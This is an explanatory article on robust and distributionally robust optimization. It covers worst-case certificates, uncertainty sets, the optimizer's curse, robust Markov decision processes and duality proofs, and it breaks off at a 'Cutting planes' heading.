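# Worst-case certificates for decisions: robust and distributionally robust optimization when the model may be wrong

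## What a worst-case certificate claims and why an optimal plan needs one

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that remain acceptable when the numbers behind them turn out to be wrong. It typically produces a worst-case certificate, which combines an upper bound on how bad a decision's outcome can be in any of a chosen set of cases with evidence that others can check. People have applied it to antennas, load-bearing trusses, inventories and the manufacture of television tubes.

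An ordinary optimization model has four parts: a decision (the quantities to choose), data (the numbers taken as given), constraints the decision must satisfy, and a cost to minimize. Maximizing profit is the same as minimizing its negative. When the cost and constraints are all linear, the model is a linear program: minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x is the decision and c, A and b are the data. Software for linear programs finds the best x and proves that no other x satisfying the constraints costs less. Unlike a worst-case certificate, this proof assumes that the given values of c, A and b are correct.

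*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the example of a company that makes two drugs from an active agent, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. The first material costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent per kilogram; the second costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. With a budget of $100,000, the optimal plan buys 438.8 kg of the second material and none of the first, makes 17,552 packs of one drug, and earns $8,820. This is the nominal solution, the best decision for the best-guess data. It depends on a small cost difference, since a gram of the agent costs $9,995 from the second material and $10,000 from the first.

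Now suppose the agent content of the second material varies by 2% and that of the first by only 0.5%. If the second material arrives 2% weak, the company has already paid for it but cannot make all the packs, and profit falls by more than a fifth, to about $6,900. A plan built for the weakest material within these ranges buys only the first material and earns $8,295. The company gives up 6% of the nominal profit, which is the price of robustness here. If weak and strong batches are equally likely, the robust plan also earns more on average, because the nominal plan then averages roughly $7,850.

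### What small errors do to an optimal solution

A much larger example is PILOT4, a problem from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that developers use to test solvers. It has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like −15.79081 and −8.598819. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that such numbers usually describe technological processes or forecasts, so at most three or four of their digits are reliable.

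At the optimal solution only eight terms of this constraint are nonzero. One of them, whose coefficient is exactly 1, contributes about 104,958. The other seven are all negative and add up to about −104,935. The difference is the required 23.387, with nothing to spare. An error of 0.1% in each of the seven coefficients, every one in the harmful direction, therefore moves the sum by about 105, and the solution misses the requirement by some 450% of its right-hand side. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, print the 450% beside an error of 0.01%, but the arithmetic fits only 0.1%.)

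Seven independent errors will seldom all take their worst values, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of errors, each error uniform between −0.1% and +0.1%. Half of the draws broke the constraint, and 18% broke it by more than 150% of the right-hand side. They report a mean violation of 125%, which fits an average over only the draws that broke the constraint. Counting the other draws as zero would make the average about half as large. Half of the draws broke the constraint because the optimal plan was exactly at its limit, so any net error in the wrong direction was enough to break it.

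To find out how common this is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 NETLIB problems. The library does not record which coefficients are measurements, so they used a rule of thumb: a coefficient was exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or equaled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and uncertain otherwise. Random errors of 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients were enough to make 13 of the 90 optimal solutions violate some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in PILOT4. They then computed robust solutions that tolerate errors of 0.1%, and this worsened the objective by at most 1% in every problem.

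The percentages need careful reading because constraint 372 is a small difference between two large totals. A shortfall of 105 units is disastrous if the 23.4 is a physical limit, but it matters little if the operator can buy another 0.1% of the flow. Of the 90 solutions, 77 stayed below the 50% mark, so most optimal plans in the collection were not fragile by this measure. However, a proof of optimality does not show which plans are fragile.

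Protection sometimes worsens the objective more than it does in NETLIB. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski design an antenna of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring to keep the signal low in unwanted directions. The nominal design achieves a level of 0.018. Real devices cannot reproduce the weights exactly, and errors in a decision have the same effect as errors in the coefficients that multiply it. With random errors of 0.1% in the weights, the nominal design's level rose to between 97 and 536 over 100 trials. The better of two robust designs keeps the level at about 0.065 with or without these errors. That is more than three times the nominal level, but no real antenna would achieve the nominal level.

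### The optimizer's curse

Errors in predicted cost do not average out for the plan an optimizer selects, because it tends to select plans whose costs were underestimated. Suppose three options each truly cost 100, and an analyst estimates every cost with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 10. Each estimate is correct on average, but the analyst picks the option with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of three such estimates averages about 91.5. The chosen option therefore costs, on average, about 8.5 more than the analyst expected.

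This is the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives the expected disappointment as 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, and shows that it shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If the true costs are 100, 110 and 120, the disappointment still averages 5.4, more than twice what the original article reported, and the analyst picks the cheapest option 73% of the time. If the costs are 30 apart instead of 10, the disappointment almost vanishes. A linear program with a thousand variables compares far more than three options, but their errors are not independent because they all depend on the same coefficients.

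The problem can occur even with an accurate model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), which uses an older name for the same effect, gives an example with no random noise. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, has a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. The optimizer chooses the maximum dose because the line is highest there. The model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit at that dose, but the actual benefit is zero.

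Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimate a model from data, optimize a decision with it and report the improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was calculated with the same kind of model that was used to choose the decision, and in 35 with the very same model. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, in which no assignment could raise expected employment, and the usual method still reported gains of around 60%. The simulation shows that this method can report a large gain where there is none, but not that real refugee matching achieves nothing. One of the teams whose evaluation they criticized has since produced estimates of the gain that do not rely on the model.

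A worst-case bound that holds for every option at once also holds for whichever one the analyst picks. Suppose the analyst with the three options adds 20, two standard deviations, to each estimate. The probability that all three padded figures cover the true costs is about 93%, and when they do, the option with the lowest estimate will cost no more than its padded figure. But the padded figure for that option averages 111.5, while its true cost is 100.

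### Stochastic, robust and distributionally robust optimization

The loss from decision x when the data turn out to be z is ℓ(x, z), which is infinite if x breaks a constraint. Analysts who do not want to rely on a single guess have three main alternatives, which differ in what the analyst must supply. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) states them in essentially the form below, where E_P is the average over the probability distribution P.

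| Approach | What the analyst supplies | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | One best guess ẑ | min over x of ℓ(x, ẑ) |
| Stochastic optimization | One distribution P | min over x of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] |
| Robust optimization | An uncertainty set U of data values | min over x of the max over z in U of ℓ(x, z) |
| Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) | An ambiguity set D of distributions | min over x of the max over P in D of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] |

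Stochastic optimization requires the most information, because the analyst must know P. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic in many settings and that the recommended decision can be sensitive to errors in P. Even when P is known, the average cost is hard to compute in many dimensions. Ben-Tal and colleagues add a more philosophical objection. PILOT4 is a single problem with one set of true coefficients. We might model how measurements scatter around the truth, but the method needs a distribution of the truth given the measurements, and they doubt that such a distribution makes sense for a single problem. A Bayesian would use a prior to get it, and the guarantee would then be only as good as the prior. Ben-Tal and colleagues also doubt that a probabilistic guarantee means much to someone who makes a decision once, such as a saver choosing a pension fund. Such a guarantee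 is more meaningful for a call centre that serves thousands of people every day.

Robust optimization needs only the set U, which can be as simple as one interval per coefficient. But it treats the most remote point of U the same as the best guess, so its decisions can be too cautious. DRO lies between stochastic and robust optimization. If D contains a single distribution, DRO is stochastic optimization. If D contains every distribution on U, the worst of them puts all its weight on the worst point, and DRO becomes robust optimization. Most practical interest is in sets between these extremes, such as all distributions close to the observed data.

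Abraham Wald developed the worst-case criterion for statistical decisions between 1939 and 1950. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied it to distributions, in the problem of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 A. L. Soyster formulated linear programs whose solutions satisfy the constraints for all data in a set, but Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two further publications in the next two decades. The subject revived around 1997, when several groups took it up independently, among them Kouvelis and Yu, El Ghaoui and coworkers, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), who defined the robust version of a general convex problem. Control engineers had come to the worst case separately, after they began in the late 1980s to criticize controllers built on stochastic optimization, which had no guaranteed margin of stability.

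### The certificate as a conditional

The robust problem can be written with one extra number t: minimize t, subject to ℓ(x, z) ≤ t for every z in U. Its solution is a decision x and a number t, and the certificate guarantees that *if the true data lie in U, then the loss from x is at most t*. Any decision x, not just the robust optimum, has a worst-case loss over U, and any t at or above that loss gives a true certificate. This holds even for a plan that a manager drew up by hand. For DRO, the guarantee is that if the true distribution lies in D, then the expected loss from x is at most t, although the loss in a single outcome can be higher.

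Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data lie in U. In the drug example, the certificate guarantees a profit of $8,295 as long as the first material is at most 0.5% weak. If a batch arrives 1% weak and the company cuts its output to match, the profit is about $7,800, which does not contradict the certificate because its condition was not met.

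Anyone judging a certificate therefore has three questions to answer, and answering one well does not help answer the others.

Showing that the bound is correct requires a mathematical proof that no point of U makes x cost more than t. For many models, a short list of numbers is enough to prove this without searching through U.

No calculation inside the model can settle whether U contains the truth. That depends on how the analyst chose U, how good the measurements were, and whether conditions have changed since. The analyst can always make U more likely to contain the truth by enlarging it, but this also raises t, and a large enough set makes the bound useless.

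The model's objective may not measure what matters. Resettlement agencies, for instance, record whether refugees have a job after 90 days, because few other signs of welfare are easy to track so early. A correct bound on unemployment at 90 days, over a set that contains the truth, would leave open how the same people fare two years later. The model's form can also be wrong. Bastani and colleagues surveyed 53 papers, three of which used robust optimization to guard against all parameters in a ball around the estimates. They object that this still assumes a correctly specified model. In their straight-line dose model, uncertainty about the slope shrinks to nothing with unlimited data, so an uncertainty set of plausible slopes would certify nearly the full benefit at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero.

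## Choosing which parameter values to guard against

A certificate applies only when the true data lie in the uncertainty set, so the analyst has to decide which errors to allow for. A plausible range for each coefficient is often easy to find, but it is harder to know how many coefficients can be wrong at once and in which directions, and this greatly affects the bound.

Suppose a constraint a·x ≤ b has n uncertain coefficients. Each coefficient equals ā_j + d_j ζ_j, where ā_j is the best guess, d_j is the largest error the analyst expects, and ζ_j is an unknown number between −1 and 1. An error in coefficient j moves the left side by at most d_j|x_j|, the coefficient's swing. A robust decision keeps ā·x far enough below b that the constraint holds even for the worst combination of errors in the set.

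### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

| Set | Errors it contains | Margin the decision must leave | Margin for 200 swings of 1 | Robust version of a linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every ζ_j between −1 and 1 | Sum of all swings | 200 | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | Σζ_j² ≤ Ω² | Ω times the square root of the sum of squared swings | 14.1 Ω | Conic quadratic program |
| Budget | Every ζ_j between −1 and 1, and Σ\|ζ_j\| ≤ Γ | Sum of the Γ largest swings | Γ | Linear program |

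A box lets all the coefficients take their worst values together. Soyster's 1973 model, which lets each column of the constraint matrix vary in its own set, has the same effect. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this model extremely conservative because it amounts to making every entry as bad as it can be. But a box requires very little knowledge, and if the ranges are right, the constraint cannot fail. According to *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015), when only the ranges are known, the box is the only set that gives a probability guarantee.

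An ellipsoid allows a few large errors or many small ones, but excludes cases in which nearly every parameter has a large error at once. A smaller radius Ω excludes more cases, and analysts usually remove any part of the ellipsoid that lies outside the box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prefer ellipsoids because they can be described with a moderate amount of data, approximate many other shapes, and sometimes follow directly from statistical estimates. The robust problem is no longer linear, but modern software can solve very large problems of this kind.

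In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) proposed the budget set to keep the problem linear. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case puts Γ coefficients at their limits and leaves the others at their best guesses. Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and Γ = n gives the box. A small linear program proves that the margin is large enough. Linearity helps most when some decisions must be whole numbers, because such problems are already hard to solve.

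### What the probability bounds require

If the errors are independent, stay within their ranges and average zero, a constraint with an ellipsoidal margin fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). To prove this, let T be the total effect of the errors and W the square root of the sum of squared swings. Each error satisfies E[exp(sζ_j)] ≤ exp(s²/2) for every number s. Because the errors are independent, these bounds multiply to give E[exp(sT)] ≤ exp(s²W²/2). By Markov's inequality, T exceeds ΩW with probability at most exp(s²W²/2 − sΩW) for any s > 0, and setting s = Ω/W makes this exp(−Ω²/2).

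The bound for the budget set follows from this one. If Σζ_j² is at most Γ²/n, then Σ|ζ_j| is at most Γ, so the budget set contains the part of the box that lies in a ball of radius Γ/√n. The budget set therefore gives at least as much protection as that part, and the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). The budget set may also contain errors outside the ball, so the ellipsoid gives a better objective for the same probability bound, as Gorissen and colleagues point out.

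A failure probability of 1% requires Ω = 3.03 or, with 200 coefficients, Γ = 42.9. Bertsimas and Sim also assume that the errors are symmetric and derive a tighter bound, which is essentially the probability that n tosses of a fair coin, each scored +1 or −1, add up to at least Γ. Their table shows that with 200 coefficients, Γ = 33.9, or 17% of the number of coefficients, keeps the failure probability below 1%. At that value, the simpler formula guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 5.7%. With 2,000 coefficients, they need Γ = 105, or about 5% of the number of coefficients.

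The saving comes from errors cancelling out, so it disappears when there are few errors. With five coefficients in Bertsimas and Sim's table, the guarantee requires the whole box. The ball of radius 3.03 also contains the whole box when there are nine coefficients or fewer. Constraint 372 of PILOT4 has only seven uncertain terms at the nominal solution, so an analyst who wants this 1% guarantee must still allow for the full worst-case shortfall of 105.

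Correlation between errors can ruin the guarantee. Suppose 200 coefficients each have a swing of 1 and the analyst leaves a margin of 33.9. If all 200 measurements come from one scale that reads either too high or too low, the total error is 200 or −200, and the constraint fails half the time. Much weaker correlation can also ruin the guarantee. Let each error be 0.2 times a shared coin toss plus 0.8 times a toss of its own, with each toss scored +1 or −1. Any two errors then have a correlation of only about 0.06. But when the shared toss is +1, the shared parts add up to 40, which is more than the margin, and overall the constraint fails about a third of the time.

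*Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets* (2021) notes that box and budget sets cannot capture correlation. One remedy is to build the set from the causes of the errors instead of from the coefficients. Gorissen and colleagues write the coefficients as a + Pζ, where ζ lists a smaller number of underlying factors and P describes how each factor affects each coefficient. The example above has 201 independent causes: the shared toss, with a swing of 40, and 200 separate tosses, with swings of 0.8 each. An ellipsoid of radius 3.03 over these causes requires a margin of 126. This is valid but cautious, since a margin of about 63 would reduce the failure probability to 1%.

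Some analysts make the set too large by choosing one that contains the true errors with the desired probability. Gorissen and colleagues explain that this gives much more protection than intended, because a constraint also holds for many errors outside the set. They give an example with ten independent errors of variance 1, which can be treated as normal. A ball that contains the errors half the time has radius 3.06. But a linear constraint with that margin fails only when one normal variable is more than 3.06 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 900 draws. A radius of zero would have been enough for a 50% guarantee. (Gorissen and colleagues give a failure probability of 7 × 10⁻²¹, but this takes the squared radius, 9.3, as the radius.)

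The smaller radius is safe only if the errors are independent of the decision. Next month's demand may well be independent of today's order, but errors in the estimates influence which option is chosen, which causes the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of three equally costly options, adding two standard deviations covers an option named in advance 97.7% of the time, but the option with the lowest estimate only 93% of the time. The same problem affects the exponential bounds when the coefficients are estimates. With thousands of possible decisions, the difference can be much larger, and the analyst may need a set that contains the true parameter values after all.

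### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim's experiments show how much nominal performance a smaller set can preserve. One is a knapsack problem, in which the decision maker picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. There are 200 items, the limit is 4,000, and each weight can differ from its best guess by 10%. The nominal solution is worth 5,592 but has roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit. With Γ = 36.8, the value falls by 1.5%, to 5,506, and the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%. Protecting against every weight being 10% above its best guess lowers the value by 5.5%.

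Their portfolio example has 150 invented stocks. The expected return rises evenly from just over 15% for the safest stock to 20% for the riskiest, while the possible deviation grows from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. The nominal solution puts all the money in the riskiest stock, which could lose 9%. The box solution puts it all in the safest stock, with an expected return of 15.0% and a guaranteed return of 12.7%. The best portfolio is the same for every whole-number Γ from 18 to 40, so changing Γ within this range changes only the certified return and its probability. This portfolio spreads the money over all 150 stocks, with less in the riskier ones, and has an expected return of 16.8%. At Γ = 30, the certified return is 13.7%, and the probability of doing worse is below 1%.

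Bertsimas and Sim simulated 10,000 outcomes and found that the portfolio fell short of its certified return about as often as their bound predicted. But they drew the returns independently, whereas real stocks tend to fall together in a crash. If all 150 stocks hit the bottom of their ranges, the diversified portfolio would return only 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for the box portfolio. The knapsack result also depends on independence. If a scale underweighed every item by 10%, the less conservative solution would exceed the limit.

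Some of the nominal performance lost to robustness can be recovered without changing the uncertainty set. Several decisions can share the best worst-case value but differ in nominal performance, and a solver may return any of them. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, which first solves the robust problem, then optimizes the nominal objective while requiring the worst-case value to stay at least as good. This preserves the certificate and can improve nominal performance but not worsen it.

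### When nature chooses separately

A worst-case bound can be too pessimistic if the set of parameter values leaves out a link between two quantities. Suppose a project costs 10p in the first period and 10(1 − p) in the second, where p is the share of the work done in the first period and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The total is always 10. An analyst who finds the worst case for each period separately uses p = 0.8 for the first and p = 0.2 for the second, which gives 8 for each period and a certified total of 16. This bound is correct, but it is 60% too high because p cannot have both values at once.

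An analyst can lose such a link just by rewriting the model. To turn a sum of absolute values into linear constraints, modellers introduce an extra variable for each term and limit the sum of these variables. The two versions are equivalent when the data are known, but in the robust version, an extra variable fixed in advance must cover the worst case of its term, even if the terms can never be large together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, see no reason to fix these variables in advance, because they do not represent decisions.

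When a fixed decision must satisfy a list of hard constraints, however, considering each constraint's worst case separately is no more conservative than considering them together. Gorissen and colleagues take two uncertain numbers that are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, each of which appears in its own constraint. Either number can still be as large as 1, so a fixed decision has to satisfy each constraint when its number equals 1. Separate worst cases become too conservative when the analyst adds them up even though they cannot occur together.

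Such sums are common in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model repeated decisions. In each period the system is in some state, the decision maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In a robust MDP these transition probabilities are uncertain, and the goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the best worst-case reward.

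*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a set of transition probabilities as s-rectangular if the probabilities at each state can vary independently of those at other states. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the probabilities for each action can also vary independently. A simple visual check is whether the same uncertain parameter appears in the transitions out of two different states. If it does, the set is not s-rectangular.

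Rectangular sets are popular because they keep the problem solvable. Let v(s) be the best worst-case reward from state s onward, r the reward, and γ a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, v satisfies

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A computer can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ. The minimizations are small, with one for each state and action. In tests with 500 states by Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, this took about twice as long as solving the ordinary problem. Without rectangularity, merely finding the worst-case reward of a given policy can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows, so no known method is fast in every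 case.

Iyengar also shows how a rectangular set can misrepresent what people know. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green, of which between 15 and 45 are blue. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, whatever the mixture of blue and green. But a rectangular set allows the number of blue balls to differ between the two stages. In the worst case, there are 15 blue balls for the announcement, so the ball is not green with probability 1/2, and 45 for the final colour, so a ball that is not green is red with probability 0.4. The worst-case probability of winning is therefore 0.2.

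Iyengar still considers rectangular sets reasonable for many problems with a limited number of periods, since uncertainty in different periods typically has different sources. Over long horizons the system returns to the same states, and a rectangular set allows the probabilities to change at every visit. That assumption may suit road traffic, because conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction. A data network operates much faster, so its conditions may stay the same between visits.

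Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, let nature change the transition probabilities in every period, because the problem with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve. The resulting worst-case cost is an upper bound on the worst-case cost with fixed probabilities, and with discounting the gap shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. This result does not help when one parameter affects several states, because their method already lets nature choose the probabilities separately for each state. Such shared parameters arise naturally in applications, according to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), and the recursive equation then typically fails.

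When a rectangular set is necessary, its form still matters. An s-rectangular set restricts nature more than an (s,a)-rectangular one, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that this typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals for each probability can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly. They instead use sets based on how well each candidate distribution fits the observed transitions.

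Iyengar tested sets of this kind on randomly generated problems about when to stop. At 95% confidence, the robust policies lost about 15% of the nominal reward, but their worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. The comparison favours the robust policies, however, because Iyengar measured the worst case over the same rectangular set they were designed for.

### Decisions that can wait

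So far, most of the examples have required the decision maker to fix everything before learning the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's article on linear programs includes a small problem that shows how costly this can be:

minimize x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The uncertain coefficients a₁ and a₂ always add up to 2, and each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If a₁ is at least 1, the decision (1, 0) satisfies the constraints. Otherwise a₂ is above 1, and (0, 1) satisfies them. Someone who knows the coefficients can therefore always achieve an objective value of 1. But the robust problem has no solution, because no single decision satisfies the constraints for all possible coefficients. Any positive x₁ breaks the first constraint when a₁ = 0.5, and any positive x₂ breaks the second when a₂ = 0.5.

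*Adjustable* robust optimization distinguishes "here and now" decisions from "wait and see" decisions, which can depend on data that arrive later. For a "wait and see" decision, the optimizer chooses a rule instead of a number. A fixed number is a rule that ignores the new data, so allowing adjustable decisions never worsens the best worst-case value. In the two-period project, a manager who sets both budgets in advance needs 8 for each period, or 16 in total. If the manager instead pays the first bill and then sets the second budget at 10 minus that bill, the total is always 10.

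Finding the best rule is usually intractable, and it is generally unclear how a computer could even store one. A common compromise is to consider only affine rules, which set the later decision to a constant plus a weighted sum of the observed data, and to optimize the constant and the weights. If the coefficients of the adjustable decisions are certain, a robust linear program with affine rules is about as tractable as one with fixed decisions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that such rules can make inventory decisions much less conservative. Affine rules do not work for decisions that must be whole numbers. For these, Gorissen and colleagues suggest dividing the uncertainty set into parts and choosing a separate decision for each part.

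Waiting helps only if the set preserves the links between what the decision maker sees and what comes later. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that, under mild conditions, adjustable decisions give no better bound when each constraint's data vary separately. In the two-period project, an analyst who gives each period its own p must certify 16 even if the manager can wait, because a first bill of 8 no longer implies a second bill of 2.

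Grand-Clément gives an example where observation nearly doubles the guarantee. A decision maker repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one always gives a reward of 1 and which always gives nothing. A policy that ignores past results can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a total reward of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin once and then uses the reward it observes to choose the right action guarantees 4.29. However, if the set also includes the possibility that both actions succeed half the time, observation does not help and the best guarantee is again 2.37.

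### Choosing a set in practice

Gorissen and colleagues recommend solving the nominal problem first and checking how its solution responds to errors. If the solution is robust enough, the analyst can stop there. Otherwise the analyst has to justify a set of parameter values to guard against. Reliable ranges for the parameters are enough to justify a box. To justify a smaller set, the analyst also needs a reason to think the errors are independent, or a description of how they depend on each other. Errors are more likely to be independent if they come from separate instruments or unrelated suppliers than if they share a forecast or a calibration.

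Past data can help, but it is better to check the total error than the correlations between pairs. In the earlier example with 200 coefficients, a correlation of 0.06 would be hard to detect in any one pair, but it raises the standard deviation of the total error to about 42, compared with 12 for independent errors of the same size. A dozen past totals would usually reveal the difference.

With enough joint observations of the coefficients, their covariance can determine the shape of an ellipsoid. The set can also be the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains all past observations. In experiments in *Mixed Uncertainty Sets for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018), convex-hull solutions did well on the scenarios used to build the set but were unstable on new ones, while ellipsoidal solutions were stable on both. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) tests a flat-sided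 set that represents dependence between coefficients and keeps the problem linear. The maximum cost of solutions from this set was nearly as low as with an ellipsoid. Box solutions had the lowest average cost but a much higher maximum. Machine-learning models can also predict a set for each new case.

The worst-case scenario is often the best clue that a set is too large. If it combines a p of 0.8 in one period with a p of 0.2 in another, the analyst has left out a constraint linking the periods. If every scenario has a solution on its own but the robust problem has none, either the set is too large or some decisions need to be adjustable. A high price of robustness is a reason to re-examine the set, but not proof that it is wrong.

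A set is too small if past data regularly fall outside it, or if its worst case is milder than something that has already happened. Simulated errors should include plausible common causes, because independent draws would repeat the independence assumption that made the set small. Solving the problem for several set sizes is also useful. In the knapsack experiment, raising Γ from 36.8 to 48.1 gives up less than half a percent of the nominal value and cuts the bound on the failure probability from 0.57% to 0.04%. When extra protection sacrifices so little value, there is little reason to stop at the smallest defensible set. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski compare using a larger set to the practice of bridge engineers, who make structural parts perhaps 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require.

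## Computing the worst case and checking the proof

The certificate states the highest cost the decision can have anywhere in the set the analyst has chosen. Finding this number for a fixed decision is a maximization problem. Researchers often call it the adversary's problem, because an imaginary opponent picks the data. The set usually contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them all, but for linear models the analyst can use duality theory to find numbers that prove a bound.

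### Dual multipliers

Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of machine time and plans to make 10 units each of three products. The best guess is that a unit takes 2, 3 and 4 hours respectively, but it could take up to 0.5, 1 and 1 hours longer. The plan needs 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 hours on the best guess, and the swings are 5, 10 and 10 hours. With a budget set, the adversary chooses ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ between 0 and 1, with a sum of at most Γ, to make 5ζ₁ + 10ζ₂ + 10ζ₃ as large as possible. (Shorter times only help the workshop, so negative values do not matter.)

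To bound the extra hours without searching, assign a nonnegative number z to the budget and a nonnegative number p_j to each limit ζ_j ≤ 1. These are the dual multipliers. They must satisfy one condition: z + p_j has to be at least the swing s_j for every product. It follows that

Σ s_jζ_j ≤ Σ (z + p_j)ζ_j = zΣζ_j + Σ p_jζ_j ≤ Γz + Σ p_j.

The first step uses the condition, and the last uses the limits on the adversary. Any multipliers that meet the condition therefore prove a bound, even if they are not the best ones, and no matter how they were found.

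For Γ = 1, z = 10 with every p_j = 0 satisfies the condition, because 10 is at least 5, 10 and 10. The extra time is therefore at most 10 hours, so the plan never needs more than 90 + 10 = 100 hours. Checking this takes three comparisons, a multiplication and a sum. With z = 12, the same arithmetic proves a limit of 102 hours, which is true but not good enough. Setting z = 9 would give 99 hours, but a checker would reject it because 9 is less than 10.

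For Γ = 2, the adversary can raise the last two coefficients to their limits, and the plan then needs 20 + 40 + 50 = 110 hours. This single scenario is a counterexample, as conclusive as the multipliers were for Γ = 1. The multipliers z = 10 and p = 0 give an upper bound of 110 hours, so the worst case is exactly 110 hours.

The best multipliers always match the worst scenario in this way. If Γ is a whole number, let z be the Γth-largest swing, and let p_j be the amount by which s_j exceeds z, or 0 if it does not. Then Γz + Σp_j equals the sum of the Γ largest swings, which the adversary can reach. More generally, strong duality guarantees that if a linear program has a finite maximum, some set of multipliers proves a bound equal to that maximum. Every safe plan in a linear model therefore has a proof of this kind.

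Strong duality also explains why the robust version of a linear program with a budget set is still a linear program. A plan is safe exactly when some multipliers prove it, so the modeller can add the multipliers to the problem as extra variables. The robust constraint becomes

ā·x + Γz + Σp_j ≤ b, with z + p_j ≥ d_j y_j, −y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j, and z, p_j, y_j ≥ 0.

Here y_j replaces |x_j|, which is not linear. A constraint that had to hold for infinitely many scenarios is now 3n + 1 ordinary inequalities, not counting sign conditions, with 2n + 1 extra variables. Solving the problem gives both the plan and its proof.

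Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove in their 2002 survey that the same argument works for many other sets. If linear inequalities describe the set, the robust version of a linear program is also a linear program. If conic quadratic inequalities describe it, which can express ellipsoids, the result is a conic quadratic program. If linear matrix inequalities describe it, which require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, the result is a semidefinite program, a harder type of convex problem that solvers can still handle at moderate size. In each case, the size of the new problem grows only polynomially with the size of the set's description. The last two cases also require that some point satisfy the inequalities strictly.

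Checking the margin for an ellipsoid takes one calculation. In the workshop, the squared swings add up to 225, so an ellipsoid of radius 1 needs a margin of 15 hours, and the plan could take 105 hours.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Testing a plan on many random scenarios can fail to show that it is unsafe. Suppose the workshop has 109 hours instead of 100, and Γ = 2. The plan is still unsafe because it can need 110 hours, but if a tester draws scenarios uniformly from the set, only about one in 830 needs more than 109 hours. A test with 100 draws has an 89% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even an intelligent search can miss the worst scenario, because most search methods stop when no small change makes the scenario worse.

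A search can still support a certificate if someone can prove how far its result might be from the true worst case. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, do this for an array of 40 antennas whose positions are uncertain by 0.03 wavelengths in each direction. To find the largest signal the array could pick up from an unwanted direction, they search 36 phase angles instead of all of them. The geometry of the circle guarantees that the result is at most 0.76% too low, so multiplying it by 1.0076 gives an upper bound.

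This method produced a design whose unwanted signal is 0.205 at the intended positions and 0.212 at the worst ones. The nominal design achieves 0.0026 at the intended positions but is extremely sensitive to position errors.

### Cutting planes

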